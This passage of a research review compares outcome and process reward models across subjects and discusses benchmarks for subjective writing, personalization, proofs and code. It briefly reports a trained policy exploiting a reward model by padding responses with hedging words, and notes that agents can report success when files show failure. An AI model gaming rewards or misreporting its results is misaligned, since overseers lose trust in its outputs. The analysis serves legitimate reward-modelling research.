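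The researchers first checked that their protocol reproduced the earlier findings in mathematics. They trained smaller models on PRM800K and labeled a solution correct for the ORM only if people had approved every step. As in Lightman's controlled experiment, the PRM's labels therefore added only the location of the error. On ProcessBench, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM overall, and the generative models beat the discriminative ones.

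Outside mathematics the ranking changed. The table shows best-of-16 accuracy across all 14 categories of MMLU-Pro, with candidates from five generators.

| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
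| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

The discriminative ORM and PRM score within a point of each other with every generator, so the PRM's advantage in mathematics does not carry over. The generative ORM scores highest with every generator, 2 to 5 points ahead of the next best. With the strongest generator, Llama-3.1-70B, it is 4 points above majority voting, while the two discriminative models barely improve on voting.

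Lee and colleagues describe the generative PRM as not competitive, which is fair when it is compared with the generative ORM. Its rank against the discriminative models depends on the number of candidate solutions per question. With four candidates, it ranks last for all five generators. With 16, it ranks last for three generators but beats both discriminative models on solutions by Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. Its best-of-16 accuracy, averaged over the five generators, is 65.5%, almost the same as the discriminative ORM's 65.6% and the discriminative PRM's 65.4%.

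The generative ORM is also much slower than a discriminative model. It takes 0.057 seconds to score one solution, compared with 0.0005 seconds, because it writes ten assessments and averages them. A developer with limited computing time might get better results by using some of that time to generate more candidates, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The team also tested the reward models on three exams besides MMLU-Pro: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (questions from 340 law exams). The generative ORM again did best overall, the two discriminative models were about level, and the generative PRM fell behind. For MedQA and LEXam, the team used only two generators, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-2-9B. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of MMLU-Pro's questions, although these exams also have answers that a program can check.

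When the team trained and tested the models on one MMLU-Pro subject at a time, both discriminative models lost a lot of accuracy, the ORM slightly more than the PRM. The generative models lost little and improved in some subjects, so they may be the better choice when a developer has only a few hundred questions from one field.

### How step errors could add up

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason why PRMs should do worse on longer solutions. Suppose a solution has T steps, and let u₁ to u_T be the true probabilities that each step is right given that the earlier ones are. Their product is f, the probability that the whole solution is right, so log f is a sum:

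log f = log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log u_T

A PRM estimates each term with some error, and the errors add up along with the terms. If the errors were independent and each had variance σ², their sum would have variance σ²T, just as the total of several dice varies more as the number of dice grows. Errors in nearby steps may partly cancel, so the theorem lets each one offset others up to k steps away, with a covariance no lower than −ρ. It then gives a lower bound:

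expected squared error of the PRM's log score ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

This bound grows with length as long as σ² is greater than 2kρ. With σ = 0.1 and no cancellation, the typical error in the log score is at least 0.2 for a 4-step solution and 0.4 for a 16-step one. The score would be off by a factor of about 1.2 for the short solution and 1.5 for the long one. The bound is higher for a generative PRM because random variation between its written assessments adds to the variance at each step.

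For ORMs, a matching theorem gives an upper limit on the error that doesn't depend on T. However, this limit follows almost directly from the assumption that the random part of an ORM's error stays bounded however long the solution is, so the theorem doesn't show that ORMs judge long solutions well. ORMs may also be less accurate on long solutions, which experiments would need to test.

The PRM theorem makes two assumptions that don't match the experiments. First, it multiplies the step scores, while the discriminative PRM in the experiments uses the lowest one. Longer solutions could still be at a disadvantage under the lowest-score rule, because they have more steps that could get a falsely low score. Second, the theorem assumes that a right final answer means every earlier step was right, which excludes solutions that recover from a mistake. The theorem describes one way PRMs could fall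 behind, but measurements are needed to show whether they do.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of length in two ways. When they sorted MMLU-Pro solutions by number of steps, both PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the solutions got longer. They also compared subjects, correlating the average number of steps with the accuracy that each reward model added to majority voting:

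| Reward model | Correlation between solution length and gain over voting |
|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.32 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.06 |
| Generative ORM | 0.40 |
| Generative PRM | −0.61 |

With 14 subjects, a correlation must be above about 0.53 or below about -0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation meets that threshold. The discriminative PRM's correlation is close to zero, so length at best weakly explains why it loses its advantage outside mathematics.

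### Right answers that follow a wrong step

Lee's team also blames the way PRMs learn to treat mistakes. Training on each solution stops at the first wrong step, so a PRM gets no examples of mistakes that are later corrected. If a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the PRM may still reject the solution because one step has a low score.

To test this, Lee and colleagues looked at the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right final answer. Both PRMs did especially badly on them. Moving from a 1.5-billion to a 7-billion-parameter base model improved the ORMs on these solutions but made the PRMs worse. The team suggests that larger PRMs may follow the assumption in their training data more closely.

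However, the test includes any solution with a marked error and a correct final answer, and some of these never recover from the error but reach the answer by luck or through reasoning that stays wrong. Rejecting such a solution is consistent with the human annotations, but the test counts the rejection as an error because it grades only the final answer. These rejections are a drawback when the PRM is used to pick exam answers, but a doctor who will act on the explanation as well as the diagnosis might want them.

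An ORM could also do well on these solutions by ignoring the reasoning and recognizing correct final answers from memory. To rule this out, the team replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores dropped sharply, and more so with the larger base model, so the ORMs had been using the reasoning. Uesato's team similarly found that an ORM trained only on final answers had learned to check steps.

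### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

The step labels are a more obvious possible cause. Zeng and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the solutions have a wrong step label, while the ORMs' labels come from an answer key and are almost always correct.

To test how label noise affects reward models, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, varying the share of solutions they altered and the chance of flipping each step. On GSM8K solutions, the discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the noise, while the generative PRM and the generative ORM were robust to it. Random flips may understate the effect of labeling errors in other subjects, because a labeling model that misapplies a legal doctrine will make the same mistake in many solutions.

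To improve the labels directly, Lee's team also had a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, replace about 60% of the MMLU-Pro step labels, then retrained both PRMs. With 16 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, the discriminative PRM rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM. The generative PRM rose from 64.3% to 64.8%. The baselines in this test differ slightly from those in the earlier table. With two or four candidates, neither PRM improved. Better labels may give the discriminative PRM a small lead over the discriminative ORM, but that PRM remains more than 3 points behind the generative ORM's 70.0%.

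Random noise in the labels didn't hurt the generative PRM in mathematics, so the team looked for another cause of its poor results across subjects and found one in how they had prepared its training text. A language model, QwQ-32B, wrote four assessments of each solution, and the team kept only those that agreed with the labels. An assessment for the generative ORM has to match on a single verdict, while one for the generative PRM has to match on every step up to the first error, which is much harder for long solutions. If QwQ agreed with each step label 90% of the time, the team would keep 59% of its assessments of 5-step solutions but only 21% of those of 15-step solutions.

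Overall, 51.1% of assessments were kept for the generative ORM and 28.0% for the generative PRM. In engineering, 37.0% and 13.5% were kept. The generative PRM therefore trained on fewer examples, and mostly on short ones. The team used the Wasserstein distance to measure how much training and test solutions differed in length. This distance is the average amount by which one set of lengths would have to shift to match the other.

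| Training data | Wasserstein distance, mathematics | Wasserstein distance, 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2.76 | 0.20 |
| Generative ORM | 2.43 | 0.53 |
| Generative PRM | 1.60 | 3.08 |

Filtering brought the generative PRM's training data closer to the test data in mathematics but moved it further away across the 14 subjects. The generative PRM tended to gain less over majority voting in subjects with a larger mismatch (a correlation of −0.63). This may be the same pattern as the earlier correlation with length, because subjects with long solutions probably lose the most data to filtering.

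A further experiment suggests that filtering explains only a small part of the gap. Lee's team relaxed the filter so that an assessment of a flawed solution no longer had to place the error at the exact step labeled. The share of assessments that survived filtering rose from 28.0% to 45.5%, close to the generative ORM's share, and the mismatch in length fell from 3.08 to 2.00. Best-of-16 accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.8%. The change therefore removed about 40% of the extra mismatch relative to the generative ORM but closed only about 10% of the accuracy gap. Most of the generative PRM's deficit must have another cause, which could be the labels, the first-error rule or the difficulty of writing a verdict on every step.

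### Cheap labels or process supervision

Lee and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the assumption that finer-grained supervision is always better, and their experiment is good evidence that it sometimes isn't. For a developer who has an answer key but must rely on a language model for step labels, the experiment clearly supports training a generative ORM if the computing budget allows it.

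It is much less certain that process supervision itself is worse outside mathematics. People labeled the steps in the mathematics experiment, while a language model labeled them in the 14-subject experiment. The PRM's advantage disappeared when both the subjects and the source of the labels changed, so either change could be responsible. To separate the two effects, researchers would need expert step labels in at least one other subject, such as law, or a mathematics PRM trained on labels from the same Llama model.

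The training settings also add some uncertainty. To save computing, Lee's team used low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. They expect the main trends to hold with full training, but they didn't test this. With LoRA, halving the learning rate lowered the discriminative PRM's best-of-16 accuracy by 1.5 points, and doubling the size of the adapters raised it by 0.5. Effects of this size could put either discriminative model slightly ahead, but they are too small to account for the generative ORM's lead.

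The multiple-choice format gives ORMs an almost perfect label for the final answer, which they wouldn't have for a legal brief or a treatment plan. It also marks lucky guesses as correct, which should hurt ORMs more than PRMs. Without an answer key, the step labeler for PRMs would lose its most useful piece of information too. The results therefore don't show which method would work better on open-ended tasks.

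Better PRM training can also make a large difference, even with the same questions and solutions. In *ContextPRM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini relabel VersaPRM's training data under stricter rules that also counted a step as wrong if it didn't follow from the previous one. The new labels put the first error earlier in 43% of the solutions. The team also limited the PRM's context for judging each step to the question and the previous step.

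In the nine categories farthest from mathematics, the PRM from *ContextPRM* beat majority voting by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. The new labels alone added 0.8 points to VersaPRM's result and the new input alone added 1.1, but together they added 4.3. In mathematics, the new PRM scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM. These results show that the standard training method, which Lee's team used, can be improved a lot outside mathematics. They don't show that PRMs again outperform ORMs there, because *ContextPRM* doesn't include an ORM trained on the same data.

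Process supervision may also have benefits that the 14-subject experiment didn't measure. The experiment tested whether reward models picked solutions with correct final answers, but not whether the reasoning in those solutions was sound. Uesato's team found that final-answer correctness and sound reasoning can differ even on grade-school problems. A reader can also use a PRM's step scores to decide which step to check.

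Reward models are also used to train models, not only for best-of-N selection. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared step rewards with final-answer rewards for training small language models on GSM8K. The share of test problems solved rose from 33.1% before training to 63.7% with step rewards and 53.8% with final-answer rewards. Adding step rewards didn't always help, since a mixture with one tenth of its weight on steps reached only 49.3%, less than final-answer rewards alone. This newer evidence for process supervision again comes from grade-school mathematics, and defenders of the method can't yet cite a comparable result in law or medicine.

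### Training a policy on one domain

Results from one domain can similarly mislead developers when they train policies. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on one domain at a time and tested it on mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. They used no reward model, because a program could check every answer. The table shows average scores before and after training on 20,000 mathematics problems. Half of these were number games in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

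| Starting model | Mathematics | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 22.5% to 47.5% | 67.5% to 64.2% | 9.1% to 22.4% |
| Instruction-tuned version | 35.6% to 50.9% | 72.9% to 67.4% | 20.8% to 25.8% |

Mathematics training improved puzzle scores but lowered coding scores in both versions. The results depended heavily on which mathematics problems were used. When the team trained the base version on the number games alone, its coding average fell to 29.6%.

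The puzzle averages combine two tests whose scores changed differently. The instruction-tuned version improved from 10.1% to 26.9% on puzzles about who is lying, but fell from 31.5% to 24.6% on Zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to use a list of clues to match people with attributes. The base version improved from 0.3% to 18.4% on Zebra puzzles, but this may be mostly because it learned to give answers in the expected form, since training on code raised the same score to 31.2%.

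The wording around a question can also greatly change a transfer result. After training on the puzzles about liars, the instruction-tuned version solved 73.2% of MATH500 problems with the prompt template used in training, but 1.8% with Qwen's standard template.

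## Testing judgement where no single answer is right

Comparisons of training methods on multiple-choice questions rely on an answer key, but many requests to a chatbot don't have one. If a user asks for a poem or career advice, no program can mark the reply, so someone has to choose the better response, and the label depends on who judges. Several responses may also be equally good, and the best response for one user may be wrong for another who wants something simpler or more formal.

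### Several right answers

The simplest case is a question with many right answers. RewardBench 2 tests this with a subset called Ties, which has 102 prompts that its developers wrote with some help from language models. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. A good reward model should score any right answer above any wrong one, without strongly favoring red over green.

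Malik and colleagues test both requirements. The accuracy test requires a reward model to score every right answer above every wrong one. The margin test requires the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one to be larger than the spread among the right answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy counts for 0.6 of the score and margin for 0.4. The table applies this rule to invented scores for three reward models.

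| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Violet | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Pink (wrong) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Lowest right minus highest wrong | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Score for the prompt | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Model B orders the answers correctly, so it would get full marks on an ordinary accuracy test. But the gap between its scores for red and violet is six times the gap between violet and pink. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from violet to red than from pink to violet, and might end up always answering "red". Model C fails both tests because it ranks pink above violet, which makes the gap negative, and a negative gap can't exceed the spread.

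In Malik's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks highest on RewardBench 2 but scores 81.2 on Ties, while a lower-ranked 70-billion-parameter model scores 90.6. Training data can make a large difference to the Ties score. The team's best reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4 after training on one preference dataset, 56.0 after training on another, and 87.6 after training on both.

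### Reward models that see differences between equals

A reward model can pass the margin test even if it arbitrarily favours some right answers over others, provided it scores the wrong ones much lower. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two abilities separately. Discriminative ability is the share of right-and-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores clearly higher. Specificity is the share of pairs of equally good answers that get nearly the same score, meaning within a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt.

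| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 80.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 71.4 |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 67.7 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 49.4 |

All four models nearly always score right answers above wrong ones, but they give equally correct answers similar scores less than half the time. On a prompt to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, a score of −1.3. Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles together, got −15.4 and −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8.

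The specificity figures may exaggerate the problem, because the team also assumes that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally bad. If a prompt asked for a color of the rainbow, a model would lose specificity for scoring "pink" above "Tuesday", even though that distinction is sensible.

In RLHF, a policy can exploit such differences. To demonstrate this, the team trained a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, the better response followed the instructions. In the other 20%, the two responses were equally correct or incorrect, but one used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the reward model's scores improved at first, then got worse at following instructions as it filled its responses with hedges. The team reduced this problem by grouping scores that were too close to separate reliably and giving each group a single value.

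Grouping lowered the Ties score of all four models because it gave some right and wrong answers the same value. GRM's score fell from 67.7 to 45.1. But grouping improved the trained policies in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14, so a higher Ties score doesn't necessarily mean a better reward for reinforcement learning. The comparisons covered only mathematics and instruction following, and didn't test whether grouping also helps a policy write better essays.

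### The response that fits the request

For longer requests, which response is better often depends on what the user asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to this. Zhou and Li started from 1,097 prompts in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four responses to each, with clear differences in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each response, designed so that only that response would fit.

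In one example about armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits a prompt that requests a precise legal definition, while a long, casual response suits one that requests an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether a reward model ranks the responses the same way when the wording changes.

Every response is therefore right for one request and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the request and always preferred the longest response would score 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-four, the same as random guessing. This removes the advantage that a general preference for length or formatting gives on many other benchmarks.

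| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |

Different models have the top pairwise and best-of-four scores, though the two are practically tied on both measures. Zhou and Li take the drop from 70% to 49% as a sign that reward models struggle to pick the best of several responses. However, a model that wins each comparison 70% of the time would win three independent comparisons only 34% of the time, so the extra candidates are enough to explain the drop. A more worrying result is that Qwen3-235B changed its ranking for about five requests in six when only the wording changed,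 although some of those changes may have affected only the order of the losing responses.

The reasoning pairs test whether the style of a correct solution suits the request. Zhou and Li had already checked that all the mathematics and code responses were correct, so a low score is not evidence that a model is bad at finding mistakes. Skywork's model gets 65.9% of these pairs right, compared with 73.1% of chat pairs.

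Language models wrote the prompts and responses, other models reviewed them, and people inspected a random 20%. The main results don't include a score for human readers. Reward models may therefore be losing some points because some prompts suit more than one response.

### The response that fits the person

Two people can also ask the same question and want different answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 pairs of answers, built from an existing dataset that records what each user wanted an answer to cover. The questions concern arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the user's points and another that deliberately avoided them.

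Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote those they found unsatisfactory. The chosen answers averaged 4.9 to 5.0 on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. The gap was much wider on the user's own points, where the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The chosen and rejected answers therefore differ mainly, but not only, in how well they serve the particular user.

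Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, with 75.9% accuracy in lifestyle, 75.5% in society and 72.4% in arts. The models in this test saw only the question and the two answers. Ma and colleagues left out the user's history because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use it and became less accurate when it was added in raw form. When Gemini received the list of points the user wanted covered, it got 98% to 99% right. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from missing information, since a model that knows nothing about the user can succeed only where the user's wishes overlap with generally good advice.

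Shortcuts may also contribute a little to the scores. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of", correctly distinguished chosen from rejected answers 61% to 65% of the time. However, unlike the reward models, it was trained on other pairs from the same benchmark. When the team paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, which suggests that the models relied mostly on content.

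The team also claims that the benchmark predicts performance in use. They used the same six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for training a small policy, then had a language model grade the results against each user's points. The benchmark's rank correlation with those grades was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalized test sets.

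With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results don't establish that the benchmark predicts anything. The narrow confidence intervals that Ma and colleagues cite for each model's accuracy don't make up for having so few models to rank. InternLM2-1.8B, the least accurate of the six on the benchmark, came second in both uses. A measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking is above 0.9 for both uses, largely because InternLM2-7B came first every time.

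### Readers' taste in creative writing

For stories and poems, a clear request doesn't settle which response is better. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the team removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

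Four discriminative reward models averaged 52.7%, barely above chance. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores more than 90% on RewardBench, got 53.1% in English and 52.0% in Chinese. Three generative reward models averaged about 65% across both languages, and one of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8% in English. The paper uses that single score to represent generative reward models when it compares them with the discriminative average, and concludes that judging taste may require written reasoning. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reason at length did no better than the others.

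The results table also has weaknesses. One of the four discriminative models, AceMath-7B-RM, specializes in mathematics. Its English scores match a much larger Skywork model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. The paper stresses that accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% between genres, but discriminative models got both of those scores on Chinese poetry. Six of the seven Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the extremes may be 2 and 9 right answers out of 11.

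Training on the task seems to matter more than the type of reward model. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) uses Reddit readers' votes to label 2,480 test pairs of stories from the site. The best judge not trained on this task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the labels 73% of the time. After training on about 44,000 similar pairs, a discriminative (Bradley-Terry) reward model and a generative one both reached 78%. A discriminative model can therefore learn readers' preferences if its training data contain them.

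Reddit readers and trained annotators may still want different things from a story. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a third kind of judge, expert screenwriters, who labeled 500 story pairs and explained each choice in writing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, so those labels reflect the taste of that benchmark's annotators. A high score on any of these sets shows agreement with one group of judges, and showing agreement with another group requires testing on that group's labels.

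### Long responses and model-made labels

Human judgments get expensive when each response runs to thousands of words. Language models produced most of the labels in *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning, and its responses average about 3,000 tokens.

A program checked the answers in the reasoning pairs. In the other four subsets, each item has one chosen and three rejected responses. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each request and scored the responses against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen response was better than the other three.

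The top three models scored 74.9%, 74.6% and 74.4%, too close to rank. GPT-4o scored 60.9%, although it had helped make the labels. When asked to choose the best of four directly, it agreed with the labels on 46.5% of the question-answering items and 57% to 60% of the items in the other three subsets. This disagreement may arise because scoring against written criteria is much more accurate than choosing directly, or because GPT-4o's preferences depend on the procedure.

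Most of the chosen responses came from commercial models, and most of the rejected ones came from smaller models. In the writing subset, the chosen responses averaged 2,779 tokens and the rejected ones 2,090. Huang and colleagues argue that detail is part of quality in a long response, which is reasonable, but a reward model that simply preferred longer responses would also score better.

The team ran a separate test whose labels don't depend on taste. They planted false or harmful statements in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and put harmless counterparts in the same places in otherwise identical copies. GPT-4o became less accurate as the responses got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than near the beginning or end. A discriminative Skywork model was less affected by length but was most accurate when the errors came late. Finding a planted error is only a small part of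 judging an essay, however.

### Whether low scores reflect the labels

A low score on a subjective benchmark may reflect the labels rather than the reward model. Malik's team preferred tests of correctness for RewardBench 2 partly because preference labels make someone's subjective choices the target. They also left out categories of safety requests where people disagree about what a model should do.

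A small calculation shows how much disagreement can lower a score. Suppose that for every pair of stories in a benchmark, 70% of readers prefer the same one. The majority among three randomly chosen readers picks the more popular story with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78

A reward model that always chose the more popular story would therefore score 78%. A model that chose it in 90% of pairs would score 73% (0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.22) if its errors were unrelated to the readers' disagreements. Excluding close pairs, as WritingPreferenceBench does, should make the labels more reliable.

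But disagreement can't explain all the low scores. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B matched 81.8% of WritingPreferenceBench's English labels, so the labels follow a pattern that the models near 50% miss. That pattern may be good writing or something easier to recognize, such as length. The chosen English texts vary about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, even though the team screened out large differences within pairs.

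A single preference label also doesn't record which quality decided the choice. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of reward models to see how much information those states held about six qualities. The model with the best average on the easier version of the test reached 91.1% for complexity but only 69.9% for coherence. Two reward models with the same overall accuracy could therefore suit quite different tasks.

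Model-made labels can also be consistent but wrong. If GPT-4o overrates long answers, the error will recur throughout the benchmark, and reward models with the same bias will score higher. More labels from GPT-4o won't remove the error, but comparing a sample of its labels with independent human labels could at least show how large it is.

Even so, tests with answer keys leave out much of what reward models are for. When a program can grade every response, developers can often use its grade as the reward, so they need reward models most for requests that no program can grade. *Beyond Correctness* puts writing tasks alone at over 40% of language model use. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores more than 90% on RewardBench but about 53% on creative writing, a drop too large to ignore even with imperfect labels. Claims that a reward model is good in general therefore need support from subjective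 tests, with scores compared to how often human judges agree on the same items instead of to 100%.

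## Testing on proofs, code, agents and images

Many tasks fall between exam questions, which have an answer key, and stories, which are judged by taste. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid, but it has no final answer to compare with a key. A program can pass every test and still be slow or insecure. An agent, a language model that acts through a browser or a code interpreter, can report success when the files or web pages show it failed. Software can check some of this work, but people or language models have to judge the rest.

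### Proofs

Every attempt to prove a theorem aims at the same statement, so a reward model has to tell good proofs from bad ones by their steps. Experts who can label those steps are scarce. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, instead used Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A Claude model writes a proof in one pass and pairs each sentence of ordinary mathematics with Lean code for the same step. It never sees Lean's response, so it can't repair its mistakes.
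2. Lean checks the code. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. A second model call decides whether a failure lies in the mathematics or only in the code, and it may repair the code once.

This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps, and 40% of the proofs contain an error. The reward model receives only the sentences, not the Lean code.

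If Lean accepts a step, that is strong evidence that the step is right, but a rejection is weaker evidence of an error because the code may be at fault. In a blind check of an early version of the data, Claude Opus 5 disputed 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct and found no error in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. The team then removed the types of failure that came mostly from bad code. In each of the two largest remaining types, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Opus 5 may have missed errors in some of those steps, but the "incorrect" labels are clearly much noisier than the "correct" ones.

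To test the data, the team used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small general model, to judge each step. One copy trained on the LeanPRM proofs and the other on the human labels of PRM800K, with the same settings and 500 updates each. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench both test how well a model judges very difficult mathematics.

| Benchmark | Measure | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
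|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | Proofs with every step label right | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | Balanced accuracy on whole responses | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Balanced accuracy on whole proofs | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | First-error accuracy | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | First-error F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The LeanPRM copy did better on four benchmarks and clearly worse on ProcessBench, which has short solutions like those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that most of that loss comes from different labeling rules. LeanPRM counts a true but unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. They haven't tested this explanation.

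The experiment compares two training sets under one recipe, so it is better evidence about training than a ranking of finished models would be. But the sets differ in both their problems and the source of their labels, so the gain can't be attributed to Lean without a third model trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model. The team also repeated the tests but not the training, so it is unclear how much the results would change with a new training run.

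The improvement was much smaller when the models had to choose a proof. Given 16 candidate proofs for each of 30 olympiad problems, the LeanPRM copy picked a correct one 35.9% of the time and the PRM800K copy 33.2%, compared with 32.4% for random choice. The PRM800K copy's choices were close to random because it accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although only 30% were correct.

LeanPRM-Bench has 200 proofs, half of which contain an error. Four commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3%, and all four mislabeled the same 26 proofs in their first runs. One of these proofs derives an inequality, defines a sum in its nineteenth step and stops before the conclusion. The benchmark labels that last step incorrect because the proof is incomplete. The commercial models accepted all nineteen steps, which is defensible if each step is judged by itself. A model trained on data from the same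 procedure can learn this labeling convention, so its score on LeanPRM-Bench overstates its advantage in judging mathematics.

### Code

Developers often reward a program for passing tests, but this requires code that can run on its own, and ordinary tests don't measure whether code is readable or secure. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) introduces Themis-CodeRewardBench, which was built to cover more of what programmers care about. It has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages, and each pair tests one of five qualities: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security.

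Some pairs come from earlier datasets, including ones whose creators ran both programs and measured the difference. The rest come from changes to GitHub projects, where the team treated the code after a change as better than the code before. They used only changes that a project had accepted and not reversed, and had several language models confirm that each change had a single clear purpose.

The table gives pairwise accuracy. The last two rows are versions of the team's own reward model.

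| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-72B-RM | 84.8% | 61.7% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 56.2% | 72.8% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% | 79.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| Themis-RM-8B, correctness pairs only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% | 78.6% |
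| Themis-RM-8B, all five qualities | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 89.8% |

Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for qualities such as efficiency and security. That description fits AceMath, a mathematics model that scores close to chance on memory and security, but it is too strong for Athene-RM-70B. Speed is the clearest weakness, since no existing model scored above 67.1% on it. The overall score makes this weakness partly less visible because 54% of the pairs test correctness.

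Existing models also judge correctness better for some kinds of code than for others. Most did much worse on bug fixes from GitHub than on contest problems, and they struggled with programs that pass most but not all tests. Some generative models scored below chance, including R3-Qwen3-14B, which scored 45.4% overall and 25.0% on readability. Tied ratings are the likely cause, and they also lowered the scores of prompted language models on RewardMATH.

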